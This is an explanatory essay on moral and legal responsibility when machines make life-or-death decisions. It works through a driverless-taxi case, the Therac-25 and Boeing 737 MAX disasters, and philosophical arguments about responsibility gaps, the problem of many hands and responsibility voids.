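# Responsibility and Fairness When Machines Make Life-or-Death Decisions

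## What does it mean to hand a life-or-death decision to a machine?

Machines now choose actions that human lives depend on. Cars steer and brake without drivers, hospital software recommends treatments, and weapons find targets. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers who study the use of machines for such decisions ask who, if anyone, is responsible when a machine's decision kills or injures someone. They also ask whether relying on the machine is fair to the people it puts at risk and to the people who take the blame. A *life-safety decision* is one in which an error can kill or seriously injure someone.

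In an invented case, a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger through a city at night, at a lawful speed, when a woman steps into the road from between two parked vans. The sensors detect her at once and the car brakes hard, but it stays in its lane and hits and kills her. Engineers who replay the log find that swerving into the oncoming lane, which was empty, would have saved her. The software had learned how to weigh braking against swerving from millions of miles of recorded driving, and in nearly all of those miles braking was the safer choice. Nobody had written a rule against swerving. Nobody seems to have done anything wrong, either. The developer had tested the car more thoroughly than the regulator required, the taxi company had maintained it, and the passenger was looking at her phone, which passengers are allowed to do.

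Real crashes come close to this. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had entered a street, and he fell into the opposite lane and collided with a driverless taxi run by Waymo. He later died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). Waymo said that its car had detected him in advance and slowed to about 5 mph. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August; Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The invented case is harder, because the log shows how the woman could have lived.

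### Degrees of delegation

People can hand over more or less of a decision. In *decision support*, a system makes a recommendation and a person formally decides. In supervised automation, the machine acts under a *human supervisor*, a person who must approve its actions or who watches and can intervene. In autonomous operation, the machine acts without a human supervisor.

| | Roads | Medicine | War |
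|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A collision warning sounds and the driver brakes | A program suggests an antibiotic and the physician prescribes | Software lists possible targets and an officer chooses |
| Supervised automation | A car steers and brakes while its driver watches | A radiotherapy machine delivers a dose while an operator stands by | A warship's system tracks and targets aircraft while the crew controls the firing |
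| Autonomous operation | A taxi drives with nobody at the wheel | An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart that has fallen into a dangerous rhythm | A munition circles, finds a radar and strikes it with no further order |

An *autonomous system* is a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A person may or may not supervise it, and calling it "autonomous" does not imply that it has free will.

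Supervised and unsupervised driving can look the same from the outside. On a freeway in Vallejo, California, in October 2026, a Tesla traveling at about 70 mph struck and killed a 71-year-old man who had walked into its lane. The driver told police that the car was in full self-driving mode, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). Drivers must supervise that mode. Police said the dashboard video shows the car braking and veering left. Any verdict on the driver depends a good deal on whether the driver or the software braked and steered, and the car's movement alone cannot show which one did.

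Waymo's taxis are a clearer example of autonomous operation. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, says such "Level 4" cars handle all driving and safety functions within a restricted area or set of conditions, without requiring a driver to take over. A remote worker can still send the car information or advice.

Formal authority also does not always show what influences a decision. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two warships nearby had identified the plane correctly. Their captains were free to object, but they did not dispute the *Vincennes*' identification because they thought Aegis gave its crew information that they lacked, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and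 Moral Responsibility* (2012).

### Senses of "responsible"

Much of the disagreement about machines and responsibility arises because the word "responsibility" has several senses. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites two different lists, by the philosophers van de Poel and Davis, each with nine senses. Five are enough for the pedestrian case. Four of those five appear, in slightly different form, in a scheme that *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

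In the broadest sense, being responsible for an outcome means being one of its causes. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The car staying in its lane passes this test, as do the woman's step, the position of the vans and the company's choice to run taxis on that street. Outcomes normally have many causes, and being one of them doesn't by itself imply blame.

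Duties depend on roles. The developer had a duty to test the software, and the taxi company had a duty to keep the sensors clean. The passenger had no duty to watch the road, though a safety driver in the front seat would have had one. Porter and colleagues insist that a duty must also be achievable. Their example of an unachievable duty is taking over an automated car instantly.

*Blameworthiness* means deserving blame for a wrong because one had enough control and knowledge and no excuse. The person must have fallen short of some standard of care or respect for others; a bad outcome alone is not enough. In the pedestrian case, it isn't obvious that anyone fell short.

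*Answerability* means owing others an explanation of a decision, and a person can be answerable without being to blame. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a strict version, on which a person who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their running example is a software agent that handles correspondence, but the same reasoning applies to the taxi. The woman's family may ask the developer why it released a car whose learned habits it could not fully list, and the developer owes them an answer, however good its reasons were.

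*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it doesn't always require fault. A court could order a company to pay the woman's family even if no one deserved blame. Someone can also deserve blame without being liable, such as an engineer who ignores a private worry about the software but breaks no law.

The car was a cause of the death and had tasks to perform, but most philosophers attribute no further responsibility to it. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss argues that autonomy alone does not make a system responsible, because it would also have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions. She does not believe current systems meet these conditions.

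### When blame is deserved

Philosophers disagree about much of moral responsibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have had some causal control over the outcome, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and been free to act otherwise.

Automation most obviously changes who has control. The developer's engineers controlled the training, the tests and the release, but no human controlled the choice between braking and swerving when it had to be made. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways engineers may lose control. They may lose control over *what* a system can do, because it goes on learning, and over *how* it does it, because they cannot trace the path from input to output. For example, they may not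 control whether a car can overtake, or understand how it will use that ability. Porter and colleagues concede that all delegation loosens control, even delegation to another person, who may also act against one's wishes, but they argue that autonomous systems substantially widen this existing gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had gone further in 2004, arguing that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, where blame for a harm seems called for but no one fairly deserves it.

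Ignorance is not always an excuse. Porter and colleagues note that a person can be blameworthy for taking too little care to find out whether an action will do harm. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, massively overdosed six patients, and the overdoses contributed to three deaths. One operator testified that she missed the sign of an overdose because she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. It is hard to say whether she was careless or the designers had taught her to ignore warnings. The pedestrian case raises a similar difficulty. The developer could not have known that its car would kill this woman on this street, but it certainly knew that software of this kind would sometimes choose badly. Whether it meets the knowledge condition depends on which description is relevant, and the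 facts of the crash do not settle that.

Freedom to act otherwise is the condition for responsibility that philosophers dispute most, because they disagree about free will. In accident cases, the question is usually how much pressure a person was under. An engineer with orders to deliver on time and a duty to make the product safe may have had little room to refuse the orders. Such pressure can lessen the engineer's blame, and it is also a reason to examine the responsibility of the manager who gave the orders.

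### Two complaints

People who object to delegating life-safety decisions usually make one of two complaints, often without distinguishing them. One is that delegation leaves no one responsible. The woman's family can't find anyone who wronged her, because everyone involved did their job.

The other complaint is that delegation treats somebody unfairly. It may be unfair to the woman, who never agreed to share the street with the car and gained nothing from the ride. It may be unfair to an operator who takes the blame for a machine he or she barely controlled. It may even be unfair to the company, if it must pay for a death it took every reasonable step to prevent.

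The two complaints can conflict, since the easiest way to make sure that someone is responsible is to appoint someone. In the University of Virginia's *Who's responsible when AI makes mistakes?*, David Danks, a philosopher at the university, describes a radiologist who must sign off on every AI diagnosis without the time to question it. This gives people someone to hold accountable, but it turns humans into what Danks calls "perpetual scapegoats". Porter and colleagues add that such scapegoating can benefit the firms and managers further back, who can escape blame when it falls on the person nearest the accident.

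Answering the complaint about fairness can also leave the complaint about responsibility unanswered. Suppose driverless taxis halved pedestrian deaths in every group of pedestrians, and the companies compensated every victim. Much of the unfairness would be gone, but the woman's family would still have nobody to blame. It is an open question whether that is a moral loss or only a painful fact.

### Moor's question

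In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the American philosopher James Moor (1979) first had to show that computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, deciding is just selecting a course of action, which a coin toss can do. In a broad sense, it also includes investigating and evaluating the options. Moor's example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring with experience. Moor argued that deciding doesn't require consciousness, since people make complex driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

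We then need evidence to judge how well a computer makes decisions. Its record of right and wrong decisions is enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but the reasons it gives for each decision matter more when the standards are fuzzy. Moor pointed to MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had objected that computers should never act as judges or psychiatrists, because the basis of their decisions must always be alien to human concerns. Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent, and that a computer may be good at treating infections even though it has never had one.

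Moor then rejected three tempting rules: that computers should never make decisions that people want to make, decisions that people make better, or decisions that people cannot override. Against the third, Moor imagined computer-driven cars that greatly reduced deaths, except when people took back the controls and the accident rate soared. There would then be a strong moral case for removing the override. Moor did keep one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first, because we judge every other decision by them. People also remain responsible for asking how the machine has been shown to be competent and why, given our values, a machine should decide in this situation at all.

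Companies now try to meet the demand for demonstrated competence with numbers. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who had come out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Moor wanted this kind of comparison, and it sets a high standard, since many drivers are not fully attentive. But it takes the car's approach speed as given, and a careful person might have approached the parked SUV more slowly.

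Moor's prohibition on letting computers choose values has held up less well. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, argues that it cannot work because values are intertwined with computer decision making. The pedestrian case supports her. The taxi's software implicitly trades off risk to a pedestrian against risk to the passenger and to anyone in the oncoming lane. No engineer set that trade-off; it came out of the training data. Moor could reply that people chose the goal of safety and the software only worked out the means, but that goal does not determine whose safety comes first when a car must either brake or swerve. Moor's prohibition covers the priorities among our values as well as the values themselves.

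## Can a machine cause a death for which nobody is to blame?

Philosophers who answer yes mostly rely on some version of the following argument.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if he or she had enough control over what caused it and could have known enough about it.
2. Some machines do things that neither their makers nor their operators can foresee or control in the particular case.
3. So if such a machine does harm, and nobody made or used it carelessly, no human deserves blame for the harm.
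4. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because it is not a *moral agent*, a being that can act for moral reasons and deserve praise or blame.
5. Some of these harms nevertheless seem to call for blame.
6. Therefore some harms seem to call for blame that nobody deserves.

The conclusion describes a responsibility gap. Premise 5 is easy to overlook, but without it the argument would establish only the familiar point that some accidents are nobody's fault.

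### When the operating manual runs out

Andreas Matthias argues for premise 2 in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting with ordinary machines. We hold the operator responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer responsible when it doesn't. In Matthias's account, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will respond to each of the operator's actions. The operator can then decide what happens, and accepts responsibility by switching the machine on. The manual can also be unwritten, shared knowledge of how a thing works. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode.

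This transfer fails when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. As it revises its own rules in use, it will eventually do things that no manual could have listed. The manufacturer therefore loses predictable control of the machine without passing that control to the operator.

Matthias illustrates this with two versions of a Mars rover. In the first, a technician on Earth steers the rover by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. In the second, the rover learns to choose its own route from stored images of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. It also falls into a hole, but the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered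 on Mars.

The loss of either rover is bad luck, which is awkward for Matthias's argument. The steered rover learns nothing, and it isn't obvious why losing the learning rover should trouble anyone more. Matthias seems to be concerned partly about scale, since he expects society to depend more and more on such machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI agents, whose rapid spread could lead to a great deal of activity for which no entity is responsible.

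Elevators in tall buildings were already learning while in use when Matthias wrote. A system of sixteen elevators might learn to keep idle cars on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, and then have to unlearn this when the conference ends. Suppose such a system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a fortune. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run. But the system learns by trial and error, so its designers have to permit errors, and they cannot predict who will suffer from them. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the error itself. The two are harder to separate when a machine's errors kill, because the sale exposed the victim to the error.

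Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for cancer cells in images of lung biopsies. It is intended for poor rural areas with no senior pathologist, so having an expert check every diagnosis would defeat its purpose. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms, which can do a healthy patient serious financial and emotional harm. Matthias argues that the programmer did the best anyone could and, if the program's limits were known in advance, cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm.

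This example fits the theory badly because Matthias mentions no learning after release, and the designers fully controlled the balance between missed cancers and false alarms. If they deserve no blame, it is mainly because they chose that balance well, not because they lacked control.

Manufacturers may know how often their machines fail, and this error rate helps to settle whether they are to blame for a death, though it can't settle the question alone. The developer of the taxi in the pedestrian case may know roughly how many people its cars will kill per billion miles, but this doesn't show whether the number should have been lower. Matthias goes further, arguing in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators performing within 1% of their optimum, doesn't help to settle who is responsible because it is no guarantee against errors. But a drunk driver can't foresee whom he will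 hit and still deserves blame, because he took an unreasonable risk. Whether someone deserves blame for a risky act depends largely on whether the risk was reasonable, and error rates are some of the best evidence about that.

Matthias does not recommend giving up learning machines. He thinks simpler programs could not handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and that people often can't supervise the machines that do, because the machines have better information or work too fast. He warns that unless morality and law find a way to address the gap, society will unjustly hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control. Others deny that control is lost in the way he describes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), for instance, traces responsibility back to the goals that people must set before any machine can learn.

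### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Premise 5 is easiest to defend in war, where some killings are crimes. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this as the least we owe our enemies, which is close to the objection that killing by machine violates human dignity. The dead soldiers' relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why.

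Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers is fair only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This argument relies mainly on premise 2, the loss of foresight and control. The comparison is generous to the programmers, though, because parents do not design their children or give them weapons.

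Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for any deaths they cause. Sparrow agrees that this approach may be good enough for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He argues that holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but don't determine it.

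So this step depends on a moral difference between a shell that drifts and a machine that chooses. Sparrow says that the sense in which such a machine "could" attack the wrong target "must remain somewhat mysterious", and this is the weakest point in his argument. He himself notes that people expect smart weapons to hit their intended targets more reliably than ordinary weapons do. If they are right, an officer who uses a smart weapon has more control over who dies, and it would be odd for that to reduce the officer's responsibility.

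That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering must move us enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. He sees no prospect of such a machine. If one existed, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be little point in sending it to fight in a soldier's place. This argument for premise 4 depends on the link between responsibility, punishment and suffering. Anyone who thinks that blame doesn't require the possibility of suffering would need another reason to excuse the machine.

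Sparrow's argument requires a machine that is autonomous enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself. He points to child soldiers to show that this is possible. They make decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they don't understand what they do well enough to deserve punishment for it. The comparison makes the in-between position believable, but it is less clear that this position excuses anyone, since many people would blame the killings on the commander who sent the children into battle.

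Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who would have to take the blame. He limits this conclusion to machines considerably more advanced than those of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to other long-range weapons. His conclusion doesn't obviously extend to the driverless taxi. The autonomous machines he has in mind have something like beliefs and values of their own, which they can revise, and nothing in the pedestrian case suggests that the taxi does. By Sparrow's standard, a company that sends out taxis seems more like an officer firing artillery than one using an autonomous weapon.

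### The wish to punish

A death on a city street usually isn't a crime, so premise 5 needs other support there. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) turns to human psychology for that support. Citing ethnographic and experimental evidence, he argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer who deserves to be punished. As robots take on more tasks, they will cause more harm, even if each robot is safer than the person it replaces, so people will look for someone to punish more often. Usually neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment, and Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*.

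He treats compensation as a separate problem, which he thinks the law can solve. A public insurance fund could pay the woman's family, or a court could apply *strict liability*, which requires no proof of carelessness or intent.

Danaher also holds that people deserve punishment for a harm only if they intended it or were reckless or grossly negligent about it; ordinary carelessness isn't enough. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when somebody was at fault. If an engineer at the taxi's developer had carelessly skipped a test, for example, the engineer would deserve some blame, but not a punishment in proportion to a death. Danaher adds that large teams build sophisticated robots, so any remaining blame is spread thinly over many people.

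Strict retributivists, who believe in punishing people because and only because they deserve it, can object that this is not a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this as a point about desert. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and what they can justly have, so his argument is more a prediction than a moral complaint. It supports premise 5 only in the weak sense that people will feel, perhaps wrongly, that these harms call for blame.

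Even so, the feeling can have bad effects. Danaher fears that people will satisfy it by blaming scapegoats, and that manufacturers could encourage this. In one experiment he cites, people held a robot more responsible the more human it looked, so a company might escape blame by giving its robots human features. People who see nobody punished may also lose faith in the law and take revenge themselves. Danaher notes one possible benefit, which is that opponents of retribution may find it easier to win support for a justice system concerned with reducing harm.

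Danaher considers holding the executives of robotics companies responsible for their products, as military commanders are held responsible for their troops. Punishing executives would be more defensible if the rule were announced in advance. But he cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. An executive who had no way of knowing what a robot would do could be punished just as unfairly.

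### Four gaps

When a machine causes a death, other kinds of responsibility besides blame can be missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The pedestrian case may involve all four, to different degrees.

The argument so far has been about culpability, or blameworthiness. In automated driving, a driver, a carmaker, software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system and several public agencies may all influence a crash. Each may have a good excuse, even if the crash was avoidable. The woman's death seems to fit this description. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly excuse themselves will have less reason to take care.

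Moral accountability, the duty to explain oneself to other people, is close to answerability. A gap arises, for example, when a doctor can't tell a patient why a diagnostic program reached its conclusion. If the woman's family asks why the car did not swerve, the engineers can describe its training, but they probably can't say which features of the street made the software brake and stay in its lane. The developer may also withhold some of what it does know from the family to keep it secret from competitors.

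Public bodies have a further duty to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. This duty applies to the regulator that let the private taxi company's cars onto the street, so residents may ask why it thought the required tests were enough. If the regulator relied on the company's data and specialists and can't really explain its decision, there is a public accountability gap. Common standards might help, because a regulator that used a shared method for validating vehicles could at least explain what it had checked. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, including such a method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

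Active responsibility is the duty, before anything goes wrong, to prevent harm and promote goals that society shares. Some people don't recognize this duty, such as a technology manager who sincerely believes that the harmful side effects of her products are not her concern. Others recognize it but lack the means to fulfill it, such as soldiers who know the laws of war but have had too little training to use a new weapon lawfully. At the taxi's developer, perhaps nobody thought it was their job to find out how the software weighed a pedestrian against the risks of swerving, which would have been a failure even if the car had never hit anyone.

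It would also weaken the case for a culpability gap, because not thinking to ask is a poor excuse for people whose job was to ask. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves think a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on public roads can deserve blame for what the car does.

### Must the machine keep learning?

Matthias thought that useful machines would have to keep learning while in use. In medicine, at least, regulators have mostly prevented this. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that manufacturers generally lock their AI devices after a regulator authorizes them, and that any later change needs controlled validation and regulatory assessment. The American regulator, the FDA, had cleared or authorized more than 1,500 such devices by June 2026. China's regulator does not allow devices to learn in use and requires identical inputs to produce identical results,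 according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* notes that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions.

Fibresolve, a modern counterpart to Matthias's lung-cancer detector, is a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. When the FDA authorized the program, it also agreed to a plan specifying which changes the manufacturer could make later and how it had to test them. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms.

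Locking removes the reason Matthias stressed most, that the maker's tests go out of date if the machine keeps changing. But he also gave a reason that applies to neural networks in general, and locking doesn't remove it. Nobody can simply read off what a network has learned, so testers have to find out by trying cases, and they can't try every street. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) uses similar grounds to apply the idea of a responsibility gap to language models that people consult for advice. It describes the models as stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one exchange to the next. The gap arises partly because nobody can easily say why a model chose a particular word, and because none of the teams behind it controls what it will say in a particular situation.

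So the argument does not require the machine to learn during use, but premise 2 is weaker if it doesn't. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Matthias holds that the behavior of learning machines is impossible to predict in principle. With a locked program, the obstacle is usually the practical one that there are too many situations to test. If the taxi's software was fixed before release, the developer could have simulated this scene, with the two vans, the woman and the empty lane, and might well have seen the car fail to swerve. The comparison with the candle also counts against the developer, since Matthias assigns responsibility for a product's unexpected behavior to its manufacturer. To escape blame, the developer has to show that it tested as widely as anyone could reasonably ask and still had no reason to try this scene.

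The manufacturer can use that excuse only once. After replaying the log, its engineers know that the car may brake in its lane when swerving would save a life. If they leave this behavior in the next version and another pedestrian dies in the same way, they can't say they had no means of knowing. The maker of a car that kept learning might have a new excuse after each death, because the car would have changed since its engineers examined it.

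## Who is responsible when many people and programs contribute?

The argument from learning machines relies on software doing things that nobody could foresee. But even when software never learns, it can be hard to find who is responsible for what it does, because many people may each have contributed a little. This difficulty is called the *problem of many hands*.

### Four barriers to accountability

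In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, by which she meant people stepping forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She borrowed Joel Feinberg's idea that people deserve blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it, and described four barriers that make it hard to identify those people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the barriers for machine learning.

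When many people and programs contribute to a system, it is hard to tell what caused a harm. Nobody in a software company makes all the decisions, and separate teams write separate parts. The program also depends on other companies' programs, and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Machine learning adds people who define the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it, and they often start from a model that another company trained for general use. Even so, Cooper and colleagues think engineers could learn to trace a harm through these contributions.

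Treating bugs as inevitable makes it harder to see when someone is at fault. If all large programs contain errors, an error looks more like bad luck than carelessness. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. A company that expects its skin-cancer detector to be 94% accurate can say it always expected to miss some tumors. If accuracy then drops well below 94%, the company may call that a bug too, even if its own negligence was the cause.

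The computer can also serve as a scapegoat, since people tend to stop looking for explanations for an injury once they have found one. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Her last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim to own their programs but use license terms to disclaim responsibility for how well they work.

Nissenbaum also separated accountability from liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Once a court has found someone to pay, other people may feel they are no longer responsible. In her sense, accountability applies to everyone who contributed.

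### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows how ordinary software can kill. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that one programmer wrote the software over several years. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that could block a dangerous beam, but for the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

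In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons, and quickly changed it to "e". The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error made it miss changes during most of that time. The screen showed the correction, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, which use a current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did after a pause, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

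AECL had already received several warnings:

- In June 1985, a hospital physicist in Georgia asked whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam. AECL's engineers said it could not.
- After an overdose in Ontario that July, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It replaced the design and told hospitals that this had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
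- Canadian regulators asked AECL to make certain malfunctions end the treatment. AECL merely reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three.
- In February 1986, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

After the Tyler accident, AECL's staff told the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, that they knew of no overdoses. Three weeks later the machine killed a second patient there. Hager and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the error, which took practice because it occurred only when they typed fast enough.

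The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it while AECL revised its plan for repairs. In January 1987 a different programming error caused another fatal overdose in Yakima. An AECL manager said that changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the overdose.

Patients and families sued, and the cases whose outcomes Leveson and Turner report ended in settlements. In one case, AECL employees questioned under oath could not describe the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled before lawyers could question him. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no official accident investigation ever took place, so little is known about how AECL managed and tested the software.

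Many people contributed, and Leveson and Turner warn against looking for a single cause, but this doesn't excuse everyone equally. The operators had learned from experience that error messages were usually harmless, and each hospital knew only about its own patients. AECL heard from several hospitals, so it was in the best position to see a pattern, and it could have told them all to stop using the machine.

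The inevitability of bugs is a poor excuse here, too. The error that killed patients in Tyler was also in the Therac-20, where students at a Chicago training center had been triggering it for years. On that machine the error only blew fuses, because protective circuits blocked the beam. If programs always contain errors, that is a reason to build machines so that a single error can't kill a patient.

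The scapegoat barrier, blaming the computer, fits this case less well. For months AECL defended the software and blamed a switch or suggested an electrical fault. Blaming the computer became tempting only after Hager found the software error, and it could then distract from AECL's decisions to remove the protective circuits and dismiss the reports.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control program that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Faulty sensor readings triggered the program on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The program, which did not learn from data, responded to the false readings much as its designers had specified, so it would be misleading to call it buggy.

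Boeing had marketed the plane as an update that would need little extra pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In 2021, American prosecutors charged the company with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the plane and its training requirements, by misleading it about the program. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented both crashes. If he is right, the FAA contributed to the deaths largely because Boeing misled it. Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, but a Texas jury acquitted him in 2022.

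Boeing itself has never stood trial on the criminal charge. Prosecutors first agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met certain conditions, then decided in 2024 that it had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the government dropped the charge in return for a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million in spending on safety and compliance (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). O'Connor said this deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he had no authority to refuse it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

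Civil courts have been more effective at making Boeing pay. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer killed in the second crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that his widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit 100% responsibility for the crash in a public courtroom for the first time.

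Boeing has accepted liability, so Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability largely no longer applies in this case. Accountability in her wider sense is still missing, because the payments do not show which people made the decisions or require them to explain themselves.

### When no single person could have prevented it

Suppose the developer of the driverless taxi releases new software if at least two of three people approve it: an engineer, a safety officer and a manager. All three approve, and the taxi running it later kills the woman. If any one of them had refused, the developer would still have released the software, because the other two approvals were enough. The release is a *responsibility void*, an outcome that no single person could have prevented.

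Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use a strict test of prevention. A person is responsible for a bad outcome only if he or she had an option that would have ruled it out whatever the others did. If the three vote simultaneously, nobody has such an option, so every release is a void. Voting in turn helps, because later voters know when their votes are decisive:

| Engineer | Safety officer | Manager | Who could have ruled out the release? |
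|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Approves | Nobody |
| Approves | Approves | Refuses | Nobody |
| Approves | Refuses | Approves | Manager |
| Refuses | Approves | Approves | Safety officer and manager |

Jiang and Naumov then ask who is responsible for the void. When all three approve, the engineer and the safety officer are both responsible for it, because either could have prevented it. If the safety officer had refused, for example, the manager would have had the deciding vote and been responsible for any release. Responsibility for the void is second-order responsibility, and the definition extends to voids at higher levels. They prove that if *n* people each act once, in turn, someone is always responsible at some level no higher than *n*.

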